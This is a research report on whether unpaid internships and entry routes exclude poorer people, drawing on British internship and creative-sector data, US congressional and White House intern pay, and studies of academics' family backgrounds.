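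Holford found some evidence that the loss is smaller for better-off graduates. In the matched comparison, it was significantly smaller for privately educated graduates and for those with professional parents, and Holford suggests that their money and contacts get them into the good internships. But in simpler regressions on the same data, neither group of interns had a clear advantage in later salary, and the estimate for the privately educated was in the opposite direction. The follow-up included 478 former interns and had a response rate of about a quarter, so the question is still open.

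These results are about unpaid work after a degree, and outcomes are better for internships in general. In the Dutch records, students who had interned earned about 20% more seven years after graduating than those who had not, though this too is only an association. Holford describes better evidence from an experiment by Nunley and colleagues, who used fictional CVs and found that applicants with an internship during their studies were 14% more likely to get an interview. Because the researchers assigned the internships at random, the difference must be due to what an internship signals to employers and not to any real difference in ability.

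If internships do help, exclusion from them matters more than sorting. *Inequality in Internships* estimates that internships account for about 12% of the link between parents' income and their children's earnings seven years after graduation. Part of that share may reflect other differences between interns and other graduates.

### The British plan for a ban

Interns in Britain are already entitled to the minimum wage if they legally count as workers, as most people doing real tasks on set terms do. The law exempts placements of up to a year that form part of a British course, placements that involve only work shadowing, and certain voluntary workers at charities. The Sutton Trust thinks most unpaid and underpaid internships are probably already illegal, but enforcement depends on interns reporting the employers they hope will hire them.

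The Labour government came to power in 2024 with a promise to ban unpaid internships outside education and training. It asked for evidence between July and October 2025 and received 358 responses. On 2 March 2026 a minister announced three steps short of a ban, set out in UK Parliament's *Unpaid internships* (2026): clearer guidance on the minimum wage, tougher enforcement through a new Fair Work Agency, and a campaign to tell young people about their rights. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Unpaid internships* (2026) concluded that there would be no ban, "at least not for now".

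In *Government response to Making Work Pay*, the UK government repeats the promise and keeps open the option of legislation if the existing protections prove too weak. It says it is worried that employers would find a way round any tight legal definition of an intern, or that interns would end up with different rights from other workers.

In late 2026 the government has still not enacted the ban it promised, though two later initiatives touch on the subject. In October 2026 it opened a consultation on employment status, *Make Work Pay* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), which could matter because an intern's right to the minimum wage depends on that status. In November it promised to make employers state the pay in job advertisements (Prime Minister's Office, *New ‘say what you pay’ law to help young people into work*, 2026). Even if that rule covers internships,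 it will not reach the many that employers never advertise.

A ban might also help poorer graduates less than its supporters hope. In a Sutton Trust poll, a third of employers with unpaid or underpaid internships said they would offer fewer places under a ban, including 9% who would offer far fewer. The remaining places would be paid, which would end the sorting of graduates into paid and unpaid internships and remove one cause of exclusion. But middle-class graduates have gained most from the growth in paid internships since 2018, and a ban would not change how employers choose their interns.

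It would probably have little effect on volunteering for alignment charities in Britain. The government does not plan to change the exemption for voluntary workers and says it does not want to restrict people who freely give their time to a cause or want to try a new line of work.

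## Does unpaid entry explain who works in journalism and the arts?

Unpaid entry probably explains some of the class gap in British journalism and the arts but is unlikely to be the main cause. The gap seems to have been about as wide before unpaid internships became common, and part of it arises before people start their careers, because people from richer families are more likely to have a degree.

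### Who works in these fields

The latest figures for journalism come from *Diversity in Journalism* (Spilsbury, 2025), a report for the National Council for the Training of Journalists (NCTJ). It uses the Labour Force Survey, a large official survey of British households. In 2024, 61% of journalists had a parent in one of the three highest groups of occupations, compared with 43% of all workers. Only 7% had a parent in the two lowest groups, compared with 20% of all workers.

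The survey reaches too few journalists for year-to-year changes to mean much. The share with parents in the highest occupational groups was 72% in 2016, 55% in 2018, 75% in 2020, 80% in 2021 and 72% in 2022. When the 80% figure came out, *Working class representation in UK journalism hits record low, report says* (Kersley, 2022) described class as the one measure on which the industry was becoming more unequal. With three more years of data, Spilsbury sees no consistent trend. In a separate survey by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, 71% of journalists came from privileged backgrounds, also judged by their parents' occupations.

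The arts look similar. O'Brien, Brook and Taylor (2024), sociologists who have done much of the British research on this subject, cite an analysis of four groups of creative occupations. In each group, about 60% of workers came from professional or managerial homes, compared with 43% of the whole workforce. People from working-class homes make up about 30% of the workforce, but in 2023 they held 17% of jobs in music, performing and visual arts and 8% of jobs in film, television, radio and photography.

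### How common unpaid internships are

Published figures for unpaid entry into media and creative jobs range from 30% to 86%, largely because they count different things. The highest comes from a poll of 2,614 graduates in their twenties in *Pay As You Go?* (Cullinane and Montacute, 2018). Of their internships, 86% in the arts (television, theatre, film and fashion) and 83% in the media were "unpaid", which included any pay below the minimum wage. Across all sectors, 41% of internships paid nothing, 21% paid only expenses and 9% paid a wage below the minimum.

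Other sources have repeated the 86% without that definition, including BBC News' *'Most' internships unpaid in retailing and the arts* and IntoUniversity's *Who Can Afford to Intern?* (2026), which applies the figure to the whole "creative sector". IntoUniversity does give the date, which matters because in 2018, two in five of the interns polled had done their internships at least five years earlier.

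In December 2024, Holt-White and Cullinane found that 30% of employers in media, marketing, advertising, public relations and sales offered unpaid or underpaid internships, one of the lowest rates of any sector. This doesn't mean that most media internships now pay properly, because the category combines newspapers with sales firms, and an employer with twenty unpaid interns counts the same as an employer with one.

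The graduate survey that Holford used gives an even lower figure because it captures only one point in time. Among people who left university in 2011–12, *Paid and unpaid graduate internships* found few interns overall, though internships were significant in certain sectors. However, in a 2024 survey reported in Creative Access' *The class ceiling and the creative industries* (2024), 67% of respondents said unpaid internships were still common in their industry.

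The 2018 poll is the most direct evidence on the internships. It suggests that more than four in five arts and media internships in the years before 2018 paid less than the minimum wage. The share is probably lower now, since pay has improved across all sectors, but nobody has published a comparable update for the arts and media.

Unpaid interns rely on their parents more than they used to. In the 2024 poll, 40% of them got money from their parents, up from 26% in 2018, while the share using savings from earlier work fell from 37% to 29%. These figures cover every sector, so they don't show whether trainee journalists depend on their families more than other interns do.

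### Unpaid work with and without family money

*Panic! Social Class, Taste and Inequalities in the Creative Industries* (Brook, O’Brien and Taylor, 2018) analysed the 2,487 responses to a survey on the *Guardian* website in autumn 2015, which asked people in creative jobs about their work, income and background. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical of creative workers, but the organisers did not tell them that the survey was about unpaid work.

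About 87% of respondents had worked for free, with little difference between social groups. Unpaid internships varied much more between groups. Among respondents under 30, 48% had done one, compared with 6% of those over 50. *There's No Way That You Get Paid to Do the Arts* (Brook, O'Brien and Taylor, 2020), a later article on the same survey, reports that the children of senior managers were far more likely to have interned unpaid than people from less privileged homes. The survey's figures for individual sectors are less dependable. In the 2018 report, 36% of workers in film, television, radio and photography had interned unpaid, while the 2020 article describes a majority in film, television and radio.

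The researchers also interviewed 237 of the respondents. They conclude that young people with family money experience unpaid work as creative freedom, while those without it experience exploitation. Veronica, a fashion designer with working-class parents, recalled students in her year who worked for free in London for six months. She could manage only three, "and that was a struggle". Georgie, a graphic designer whose parents had professional jobs, said unpaid work had "always been a choice" and that she had never felt she needed it to get a job.

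Money also makes it easier to refuse unpaid work. Ellie, a theatre designer with parents in managerial jobs, had a miserable, badly paid first job and decided to refuse unpaid work she didn't enjoy from then on. Sean, whose parents had working-class jobs, said success for him would be a few opportunities and "occasionally getting paid, perhaps". A count of who has worked unpaid wouldn't show this difference, because someone who can afford to turn down a bad unpaid job may do less unpaid work than someone who can't.

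The interviews don't divide as neatly by class as the conclusion implies, because two interviewees from professional families don't sound as if they had much freedom. Louisa said job agencies had told her there was "no way in hell" she would get into publishing without an unpaid internship. Emily described a string of internships over about six months, nearly all unpaid.

The 2018 report attributes both women's words to one interviewee from a working-class background, "Sarah". The 2020 article describes each woman separately and in more detail, so it is probably the correct version. If so, two of the clearest accounts of having to work unpaid came from middle-class interviewees. A safer reading is that most young entrants felt pressure to work unpaid, and that family money affected how long they could keep going and what they could refuse. The researchers say that newcomers of every class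 saw unpaid work as inevitable.

Older interviewees of all classes were more likely to describe working for free as a favour or a pleasure. Some of them had started with help from the state. Kerry, a theatre-maker with working-class parents, lived on the Enterprise Allowance Scheme while she was becoming a stand-up comedian. The scheme, in effect a stipend, paid unemployed people a weekly sum while they started a business.

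### Has the gap grown?

If unpaid internships were the main barrier, the class gap should have widened as they spread. This can be checked against *Social Mobility and 'Openness' in Creative Occupations since the 1970s* (Brook, Miles and colleagues, 2023), which uses linked census records for 1% of the population of England and Wales. The records show what jobs people had as adults and what jobs their parents had when they were growing up. They include about 5,400 people who had worked as artists, musicians or performers, or in media, publishing, museums or libraries.

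The table compares the oldest and youngest groups when they were in their twenties. "Top class" means higher managers and professionals, such as doctors and lawyers. The last row is calculated from the others by dividing the over-representation of people from the top class in creative work by the figure for people from the working class.

| | Born 1953–62 | Born 1983–92 |
|---|---|---|
| Creative workers from the top class | 12.1% | 24.6% |
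| All workers from the top class | 7.1% | 16.1% |
| Creative workers from the working class | 16.4% | 7.9% |
| All workers from the working class | 37.6% | 21.0% |
| Advantage of the top class over the working class | 3.9 times | 4.1 times |

The share of creative workers from working-class homes halved, which helps explain why older actors and artists remember a more open profession. But that share nearly halved across all jobs too, because fewer children now grow up in working-class homes. The relative advantage of a top-class background in getting creative work barely changed. Brook, Miles and colleagues found the same using a statistical model, in which the advantage was about fourfold and did not change significantly between generations.

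Judging by the 2015 survey, unpaid internships became common over roughly the same period. Most respondents over 50 would fall by age in the table's first group, and those under 30 in its second. So the class gap appears to have stayed about the same despite a large rise in unpaid internships.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The growth of universities might have opened creative work to some people while internships closed it to others. The youngest group also contained only 681 creative workers, too few to rule out a modest widening. The most serious objection is that older respondents had worked for free about as often as younger ones, though not in internships. Unpaid work, of which internships are the latest form, could have kept poorer people out all along.

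Comparing sectors gives another reason to doubt that lack of pay is the main barrier. In the 2018 poll, the share of working-class graduates was 57% lower among finance interns than among graduates in general, 34% lower in law and 32% lower in the arts. Working-class graduates were only slightly under-represented in the media, even though 83% of media internships were unpaid. If pay were the main barrier, the media should have had one of the largest gaps, though the number of interns in each sector was small. Employers advertised finance and law internships less often than those in other sectors, and people more often got them through personal contacts.

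### Schooling, location and contacts

Journalism may lose many working-class people before they can apply for an internship. In 2024, 93% of journalists had a qualification above school level, compared with 51% of all workers. Spilsbury points out that employers mostly recruit graduates, who are more likely to come from better-off homes. In creative occupations, 69% of workers have a degree, compared with 26% of the workforce. O'Brien and colleagues describe a degree as the strongest predictor of entering creative work.

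In the census records, the advantage of a top-class background is fourfold overall, just over twofold among graduates and more than threefold among people without degrees. Unequal access to university seems to account for part of the gap, but graduates from poorer homes still have much worse odds than other graduates, possibly because they went to less prestigious universities. In the Russell Group, an association of leading research universities, 37% of students on creative courses come from upper-middle-class homes and 11% from working-class ones. Across all universities, the two shares are about equal.

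Some of the sorting happens in childhood. *A Class Act* (Holt-White, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) found that 43% of high-profile classical musicians had been to private school, compared with 8% of pop stars and about 7% of the population. Both careers are insecure, but a classical musician usually needs years of lessons first. A stipend at 22 would come too late for someone whose parents could not afford lessons.

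London has 31% of jobs in the creative industries, and in 2018 an unpaid internship there cost at least £1,100 a month in living expenses. People who grew up in London are more likely to enter creative work, even among graduates. One possible reason is that they can live with their parents for free. However, Brook, Miles and colleagues found no significant difference between classes in how much a London childhood helped, although free housing should matter most to working-class people because richer families can pay rent. Some working-class families may not have a spare bedroom, and the advantage could come from schools or contacts instead.

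Having a parent in a creative occupation greatly improves someone's chances of entering it, but so few people have one that this accounts for only 1–2% of recruitment. Wider contacts could matter much more, since they include family friends, teachers and former colleagues. In the 2024 poll of graduates in all sectors, internships found through personal networks were also less likely to pay at least the minimum wage (30%, compared with 53% of those found through an advertisement). An intern may therefore need both a contact to get the place and savings to take it up.

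### Taste and insecure pay

Employers may also prefer people who share their tastes. The *Panic!* report cites American research by Koppman on this "cultural matching". It also reports that, in a government survey, British people in arts and media jobs had been to about four times as many kinds of arts event in the past year as people in working-class jobs, and about a third more than other professionals. But these people already had the jobs, which may have given them free tickets and colleagues to go with, so the figures don't show that employers turned anyone down for their tastes.

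Low and irregular pay after entry may push poorer people out, or steer them into safer work. Tate, which runs several British art galleries, followed young people in its Circuit programme for two years. Those with the least family money wanted "less prestigious but stable work in the arts", such as marketing, and supported themselves by working in bars, shops and call centres while they looked for it. This would leave the riskier and more prestigious jobs to people with more family money, even if every internship were paid.

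In the census records, class background had no significant relationship with whether people left creative work once they were in it. The one clear pattern was that women with dependent children left, usually to do no paid work, so caring duties may matter more than class at this stage. However, censuses are ten years apart, so they would miss an actor who tried for three years between censuses, ran out of money and became a teacher.

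### What happened when institutions paid

There is little direct evidence on whether paying entrants widens access. The Art Institute of Chicago used a grant to turn its unpaid internships into paid ones. According to the Greenlining Institute, an American advocacy group, an evaluation found that most of the interns learned about museum careers they had not known of, but they might have learned this without being paid. The group gives no figures on whether the mix of class backgrounds among interns changed or how many interns went on to museum jobs, which would show whether pay had widened access.

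The best-documented scheme in British journalism, the NCTJ's Journalism Diversity Fund, pays for training, not internships. The NCTJ says the fund has helped more than 600 people train and enter the industry over two decades, or about 30 a year. The UK has about 74,000 journalists, so even if all 600 were still working and none could have trained without the money, they would make up less than 1% of the profession. The fund could therefore have changed hundreds of careers without visibly affecting the national figures. A count of bursaries also can't show how many recipients would have entered journalism without one.

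The industry has also been losing junior jobs. City St George's' *UK journalism in the 2020s* notes that almost 300 local newspapers have closed since 2005, and that many national journalists used to train at such papers. Robyn Vinter, a *Guardian* journalist from a working-class background who calls herself a "statistical anomaly", started at a trade paper, *Farming Weekly*. Newcomers without family money need jobs like that, and there would be fewer of them than before even if employers stopped taking unpaid interns.

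## What changed when policy internships began to pay?

Members of the US House of Representatives now pay about ten times as many interns as they did in 2018, the year before Congress gave them a separate allowance for intern pay. Whether this has let in more people from poorer families is unknown, because Congress kept no record of who its interns were when most of them were unpaid.

More than half of the congressional staff surveyed in 2020 said they had begun as interns. A former adviser to a Republican leader told Bloomberg Government that interviewers for entry-level jobs soon ask about previous experience in Congress, so internships serve to screen applicants as well as train them.

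### From a few hundred paid interns to thousands

*About 90% of US House members don't pay their interns* (Drabold and Dennin, 2017) checked the policies of all 435 voting members and found that about 8% regularly offered paid internships. The campaign group Pay Our Interns got similar results by calling offices, meeting members and reading their websites: 8% of Republican offices and 3.6% of Democratic ones paid, according to the Washington Examiner's *More Republicans pay their interns than Democrats*. A larger share of Senate offices paid, but still fewer than half. New Hampshire Public Radio (2017) interviewed Maz Do, a student who worked four days a week in a congressman's office and the other three in a sandwich shop, and slept on an air bed in a friend's living room.

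These surveys probably missed some paid interns, because offices did not always advertise pay. The Texas Tribune found that at least 14 House members from Texas paid some of their interns, but none mentioned it on their websites. In *Congress's Paid Internships*, Scott and Alexander used the House's 2018 spending records to find that 155 of 447 members, or 35%, had paid at least one intern. Paying one intern is a looser test than regularly offering paid internships, and some of these interns received only their travel costs.

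The difference affects how large the later change looks. In testimony printed in the House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress' *Professionalizing & Enriching the Congressional Internship and Fellowship Experience* (2022), Carlos Mark Vera of Pay Our Interns said the share of House offices with paid internships had risen from under 10% to over 90%. Measured by payroll records at both dates, the share rose from 35% to 92.5%, still a large change in a single year.

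One reason House members did not pay interns was a limit on staff. A member may employ 18 permanent staff and four others, and each paid intern took one of those four places. The House had run a separate scheme from 1973 to 1994 that offered $1,000 for a two-month internship, but Congress stopped funding it.

In September 2018 Congress passed a law that provided $8.8 million for House interns and $5 million for Senate interns, or $20,000 a year for each House office and $50,000 for each Senate office. House interns paid from this money did not count towards the staff limit. Between April and September 2019, 92.5% of House offices and 96% of Senate offices used the money to pay at least one intern, according to Workplace Fairness' *Paid Congressional Internships*. They paid about 3,800 interns in those six months, including about 2,300 in the House, which had paid 576 in all of 2018.

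Each intern did not get much. House interns received $1,613 on average for about 32 days, and Senate interns $1,987 for about 30 days. A one-bedroom flat on Capitol Hill cost $2,418 a month at the time. (MATS, the alignment fellowship, pays about as much in a week as the average House intern received in total.)

The House allowance rose to $25,000 per office for 2020, and offices could now also use it for interns in their home districts. In June 2021 a House committee approved a further rise to $35,000, according to Roll Call's *Interns ‘literally couch surf’ in DC* (2021). Congress still sets money aside for interns, but offices don't have to pay them. Eckman (2025) explains in *Internships in Congressional Offices* that House members may pay interns at any annual rate from $1,200 to $38,500, that the minimum wage does not apply, and that an office may take any number of unpaid interns.

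The upper end of that range would cover a room in Washington. The House's human resources office advertised an autumn 2026 internship at $36,834 a year, or about $3,070 a month before tax, with no help towards moving costs. That is roughly double the average monthly pay for interns in members' offices in 2019, although one advertisement doesn't show what members pay now.

### Who received the money

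The main evidence on paid interns comes from *Who Congress Pays*, a 2021 report for Pay Our Interns led by the sociologist James Jones, a former paid congressional intern. Congress publishes the names of its paid interns. The researchers searched online for each intern listed from April to September 2019, using photographs and profiles on LinkedIn, Facebook and Twitter to identify their race and university. Jones writes in The Conversation that they identified the race of 95% of House interns and 96% of Senate interns. Some of these identifications must be wrong, but probably too few to explain the wide gaps in the table.

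The last column comes from an earlier survey by Jones, described in Roll Call's *House members reluctant to respond to survey about intern diversity* (2020).

| | US undergraduates | Paid interns in Congress, April–September 2019 | Interns in House offices that answered a survey, July 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 52.6% | 76.3% | 64% |
| Black | 15.4% | 6.7% | 13% |
| Latino | 20.2% | 7.9% | 5% |
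| Asian or Pacific Islander | 7.6% | 7.1% | 11% |

About 49% of the paid interns had attended private universities, compared with 26% of undergraduates nationally. Vera told the House committee that the researchers found "virtually zero" students from community colleges, the two-year public colleges that usually charge the lowest tuition.

Geography explains some of the private universities' share of interns. Five private universities in Washington supplied 373 of the interns, according to Roll Call's *Racial gap persists among Capitol Hill interns* (2021). Their students often have somewhere to live already, and many chose the city because they wanted to work in politics. But without those five universities, the private share would still be about 44%, assuming the researchers identified nearly everyone's university.

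University type is also only a rough guide to family wealth. Private universities have poor students too, and one of the five is Howard, a historically Black university. Race is an imperfect guide as well, and the two measures can conflict. Republican members were more likely than Democrats to hire white interns but less likely to hire from private universities. The study did not measure parents' income or occupation, so it can't show which party's interns came from richer homes.

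### The missing baseline

Roll Call reported that the study had found "limited impact so far" from paying interns. The study could not measure an impact, because nobody knows what the figures were before the allowance. The payroll data are consistent with either a fall or a rise in the share of interns from private universities. If that share was 60% in 2018, a fall to 49% in the first year of the allowance would be a striking success, but if it was 40%, access had become narrower.

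Data on unpaid interns in 2019 are also missing. Offices decided which interns to pay. If they favoured those who needed the money, the unpaid interns were richer than the paid ones, and Congress as a whole was less open than the study suggests. If they favoured well-connected interns they wanted to please, the reverse could be true. The study also leaves out interns placed and paid by outside bodies, such as the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, so it probably understates the number of Black interns.

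Pay Our Interns describes Jones's survey as a baseline, but he carried it out in July 2019, after the allowance had begun. Both sets of figures come from that summer, so the lower white share in Jones's survey doesn't mean that interns became whiter once offices paid them. Jones approached a random sample of 106 House offices, and only slightly more than half answered in full. Members who were newly elected, women or former interns were more likely to respond, and their interns may not have been typical.

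Comparing interns with all undergraduates also can't show whether poorer students didn't apply or whether offices turned them down. More money would mainly help with the first problem. Congress would need records of applicants as well as interns to tell the two apart.

Jones (2021), in *Written Testimony of Dr. James R. Jones*, asked Congress to collect data on paid and unpaid interns, including their socio-economic status. A 2020 spending bill that did not pass had included a narrower proposal to record the demographics of paid House interns. Researchers could still look up the 576 interns on the 2018 payroll and compare them with the many who were paid after the allowance began, but this would miss most of the earlier interns, who were not on the payroll. No published study seems to compare the backgrounds of all interns before and after 2019.

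### Rent, recruitment and favours

Even without national figures, there is good reason to think that pay helped some people. Brandon Hatch, an intern for a Republican congressman from Utah, told Scott and Alexander that $1,500 a month had let him come to Washington with his family. Ravi Perry, who now chairs Howard's political science department, did an unpaid internship about twenty years before the study. He could take it only because his former Spanish teacher's brother lent him an empty flat for the summer. He would not have needed that favour if a stipend had covered his rent.

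A stipend can widen the pool of applicants only if people know about it. Vera recalled visiting a college in Wisconsin, where a student held up a phone showing that the local member's website described all the office's internships as unpaid. Vera knew that the member paid some of them, and correcting the website would have cost almost nothing.

Universities also differ in how much they help students get internships. Texas A&M placed 41 interns through two programmes of its own, and the University of Michigan has sent students to Washington for more than fifty years. At George Mason University, the official who helps students find internships said many congressional offices contact her directly about openings. Vera argues that community colleges and state universities can't compete with institutions with large endowments and staff for this work. He suggests that members of Congress approach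 colleges in their own districts, perhaps with a half-hour online talk.

Members also choose interns as they please. Brad Fitch, who then ran an organisation that trains congressional staff, said they sometimes "grant favors to friends". The allowance is not means-tested. One Democratic member planned to reserve the money for interns who needed it, while another paid all eligible interns the same because they did the same work. Vera pointed out that an office could legally spend its whole allowance on the children of donors.

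Paying interns limits favours to relatives, because a House member may accept unpaid help from close relatives but may not put them on the payroll. A relative can still take a paid internship with another member. Paying interns can also exclude people who are not US citizens, because the government generally may not use this money to pay them.

Paying interns may have reduced the number of entry-level jobs they hope to get. Awan, in *When Interns Become Infrastructure*, counts more than 5,750 interns in House members' offices in 2025, or about two for every ten staff members, twice the ratio in 2020. The number of staff assistants, legislative correspondents and aides, the main entry-level jobs, fell from 1,883 in 2016 to 1,574 in 2025. Awan thinks offices with flat budgets may be using interns in place of permanent junior staff. This is plausible, since the intern allowance is separate from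 the budget that pays other staff. But budgets were also under pressure for other reasons, and the figures don't show how many of these jobs would have survived without the allowance.

If Awan is right, Congress has made internships more affordable but the jobs that follow harder to get. An internship may be nearly essential for getting a job in the House, but only 13% of House interns since 2009 have stayed there or returned.

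### The White House started paying, then stopped

Jaylin McClinton borrowed $6,000 from a credit union to take an unpaid White House internship, with his retired grandfather as co-signer. He told Roll Call that most of the other interns had parents paying their bills. Some of the rest worked as waiters or baristas, so they could not arrive early or stay late and missed talks by senior officials. At one of these talks, a short conversation with Michelle Obama persuaded McClinton to go back to Chicago, where he worked for a state representative and later for the Obama Foundation. By 2021 he was a law student and still had not fully repaid the loan.

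In June 2022 the Biden administration announced that it would pay White House interns $750 a week, to help "remove barriers to equal opportunity" for people on low incomes, Fortune (2022) reported. Part-time interns received $375 for working 15 to 34 hours a week, according to the White House's *Internship Opportunities at The Executive Office of the President*. The rules barred interns from taking outside money for the internship, so a rich university could not top up its own students' pay.

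Under the Trump administration, White House internships are unpaid again. The White House provides no housing and tells applicants to seek help from their universities or non-profits. Any outside funding needs approval in advance. Interns work nine to six on weekdays, with at most half a day off a week, which leaves little time for a paid job. An intern without family money now depends largely on finding a sponsor, and students at universities with internship funds have an advantage.

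The White House does not appear to have published figures on its interns' family backgrounds in either the paid or the unpaid years. Even with such figures, the effect of starting and then stopping pay would be hard to isolate, because the administration changed along with the pay and applicants must now show commitment to its mission. Different people would probably have applied even if the stipend had stayed.

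### Does higher pay attract poorer people?

Campaigners assume that higher pay will bring in people with less money. Carnes and Hansen (2016), in *Does Paying Politicians More Promote Economic Diversity in Legislatures?*, tested a similar idea in American state legislatures, where salaries ranged from nothing in New Mexico to more than $75,000 a year in California, Michigan and New York. They compared salaries with legislators' occupations in all fifty states in 1979, 1993, 1995 and 2007, counting legislators as working class if their main job had been manual, clerical, service-industry or union work.

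Working-class people made up around 52% of the public, but about 7% of legislators in states that paid next to nothing and about 2% in states that paid more than $75,000. After adjusting for session length, staff numbers and a range of political and economic conditions, Carnes and Hansen found that each extra $10,000 of salary was associated with a drop of 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points in the working-class share of legislators. They also looked for a threshold below which higher pay helped workers and above which it attracted professionals, but found no sign of one.

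They suggest that a higher salary makes office more attractive to professionals, who then crowd out workers. In a 2012 survey of candidates, professionals in better-paying states were less likely to have worried about losing income when they first ran. Among working-class candidates, this worry was about equally common whatever the state paid. But only 52 of the 1,907 respondents were working class, and the survey reached only people who had decided to run, so it left out workers whom low pay had put off.

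The comparison between states can't prove that higher salaries keep workers out of the legislature, because states that pay well may differ in other ways that the researchers didn't account for. When they looked at changes over time, states that raised salaries the most did not gain or lose working-class legislators compared with the others. This makes it less likely that higher pay keeps workers out, but it doesn't support the idea that higher pay helps them get in.

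*Does Better Pay Make Better Politicians?* examines a law that gave all members of the European Parliament the same salary, when salaries had previously differed by up to a factor of ten. Comparing countries where pay rose by different amounts gives a stronger test of cause and effect than comparing states at one time. Higher pay led to more competition for seats, but the people elected had gone to less selective colleges. The study treats this as a fall in quality. Someone concerned about access might welcome it, though people who went to less selective colleges don't necessarily come from poorer families.

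The American result applies only partly to interns. A legislature has a fixed number of seats, so each professional attracted by a higher salary can displace someone else. But Congress greatly increased the number of paid internships, which leaves more room for both rich and poor. A stipend of $1,600 is also unlikely to draw people away from well-paid careers, although $38,500 a year might attract students who would otherwise spend the summer at a company.

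The lack of a threshold is even weaker evidence. A legislator in a state with short sessions and almost no salary can often keep another job, but a full-time intern in a distant city usually can't, so the first few thousand dollars should matter more to the intern.

The finding may apply best to routes that have an unpaid stage before the paid one. Carnes and Hansen point out that losing wages during a campaign may deter workers from running more than low pay in office does. A higher salary doesn't help someone who can't afford to campaign. A generous fellowship would have the same weakness if it mainly admitted people with a record of unpaid projects.

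## How do family money and caring duties affect academic careers?

Among Americans with a PhD, class background mostly affects which academic jobs people get, while caring duties affect whether they stay in academic science. Lack of money probably matters most earlier, when someone has to pay for students' research experience and conference trips.

### The families professors come from

In *Socioeconomic roots of academic faculty*, Morgan, LaBerge and colleagues (2022) analysed survey responses from 7,204 professors in eight subjects about their parents' education. All held tenured or tenure-track posts in US departments that award doctorates. About 22% of the professors, and 26% of those in computer science, had a parent with a PhD, compared with less than 1% of American adults around the time the professors were born. They estimate that professors are 12 to 25 times more likely than the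 public to have such a parent, and the share of professors who do has hardly changed in half a century.

Only about 15% of the professors who were approached answered. Those who did were typical in rank and university prestige, but nobody knows whether their families were typical. About a quarter grew up abroad, so the American public is an imperfect comparison group for them.

Economics has better data because the US government surveys everyone who earns a doctorate, and more than nine in ten reply. *Socioeconomic Diversity of Economics PhDs* (Schultz and Stansbury, 2022) uses these records to compare 10,063 economists who graduated between 2010 and 2018 with about 470,000 people in other subjects. The table covers only people born in the United States.

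| | No parent with a bachelor's degree | A parent with a graduate degree |
|---|---|---|
| Americans of similar age | 66% | 13% |
| People with a bachelor's degree | 44% | 29% |
| PhDs in all subjects | 26% | 50% |
| Economics PhDs | 14% | 65% |
| Economics PhDs from the 15 top-ranked programmes | 6% | 78% |

Almost 70% of people who earn US economics doctorates were born abroad, so the table describes a minority of them. Among those born abroad, 30% had no parent with a bachelor's degree, still the lowest share of any large subject.

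Part of the gap between economics and other subjects opens before the PhD. Among American economics undergraduates, 22% had no parent with a degree, compared with 42% of all undergraduates, and future economists more often went to private universities. A substantial gap remained after Schultz and Stansbury adjusted for undergraduate subject, university, race and sex. In an interview with the Stone Center (2024), Stansbury speculated that weaker school preparation in mathematics and the way universities teach introductory economics might put off poorer students.

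### Money or know-how?

Parents with degrees tend to have more money, but they also know how universities work and may know people inside them. A survey of parents' education can't separate these advantages.

Morgan and colleagues also roughly estimated family income by asking professors for the postcode where they grew up and looking up local incomes. The typical professor came from an area with a median household income of $73,000, about 24% above the national figure. This gap is modest compared with the gap in parents' education, as professors were at least twelve times as likely to have a parent with a PhD. That suggests know-how matters more than wealth. However, postcode averages hide differences between neighbours, so professors' families may have been richer than the comparison implies. Professors from richer areas also tended to work at more prestigious universities, even after the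 researchers allowed for their parents' education and where they did their PhD.

Stansbury and Rodriguez (2026) made a stricter comparison, between people who took the same PhD programme at about the same time. One group had parents with no degree, and the other had a parent with a graduate degree other than a PhD, such as a law or medical degree. The comparison left out children of PhDs, who may have advantages specific to academia. The two groups were equally likely to end up in tenure-track posts, which are permanent or can become so. But the first-generation graduates were 10% less likely to get a permanent post at a leading research university, and they earned 3% less.

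Money doesn't seem to explain the gap. It stayed the same when Stansbury and Rodriguez allowed for student debt, and it was similar for people with and without children. Differences in published research explained at most two-fifths of the gap in university rank. First-generation academics had fewer co-authors, and in a separate survey of at least 2,000 professors, many described unwritten rules of speech, dress and self-promotion that they had never learned at home. Stansbury and Rodriguez conclude that contacts and cultural knowledge are the likely causes.

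This is good evidence about careers after a PhD but much weaker on who can afford to start one, because everyone in the comparison had already finished. Debt is also only a partial measure of wealth, since two people may both have no debt while only one has parents who could lend them a deposit on a flat.

The finding that class doesn't push people out of academia seems to conflict with the results of Morgan and colleagues. They found that 22.2% of professors had a parent with a PhD, compared with 11.8% of people finishing doctorates. But they surveyed only departments that award doctorates, so their figures leave out first-generation graduates who teach at small colleges. Stansbury and Rodriguez count those graduates as having stayed in academia.

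### Research experience without pay

American students usually need research experience before starting a PhD. According to *The Research Guide* (2026), about 22% of final-year students say they have done research with a professor, and the share ranges from roughly 16% to 43% depending on the type of institution. Professors prefer students who already have experience, which beginners can't get until a professor takes them on.

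*Combating Anti-Blackness in the AI Community* (2020) expresses the number of undergraduates a department can mentor as C = U + P, where U is the number of unpaid places and P the number of paid ones. If only well-off students can afford to work unpaid, everyone else has to compete for the paid places. Suppose a department has ten places of each kind, and half of its students are poor. If poor students get half of the paid places, they fill only five of the twenty places, or a quarter, despite being half of the students.

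The formula is an argument, not a finding, and it assumes that no poor student works unpaid. The British polls of interns show that some do, so the real loss is probably smaller than the formula implies.

*Sociodemographic factors and research experience impact MD-PhD program acceptance* reports that applicants for joint medical and research degrees who had a graduate-educated parent averaged 2.4 research experiences, compared with 2.0 for first-generation applicants. The average was 2.4 for applicants from the richest fifth of families and 2.1 for those from the poorest fifth. These gaps are small, but students who never found a research place probably didn't apply, so they aren't counted. The averages also treat a summer of washing glassware as equal to two years on a project.

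These figures also do not show that lack of pay caused the gaps. *Unpaid work and access to science professions* acknowledges the same weakness in the British data on science graduates.

Researchers disagree about how much pay matters to students. *Long‐term studies should provide structure for inclusive education and professional development* reports a survey of 27 long-running ecological field studies, about half of which paid their students. About a third of the projects ranked salaries as the least helpful thing they could offer, while another third ranked them first or second. *Centering voices of scientists from marginalized backgrounds to understand experiences* reports that in climate adaptation science, scientists from marginalised groups ranked funding for undergraduates as a top priority, while other scientists ranked it last. One explanation it offers is that scientists who once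 worked unpaid regard unpaid work as a rite of passage.

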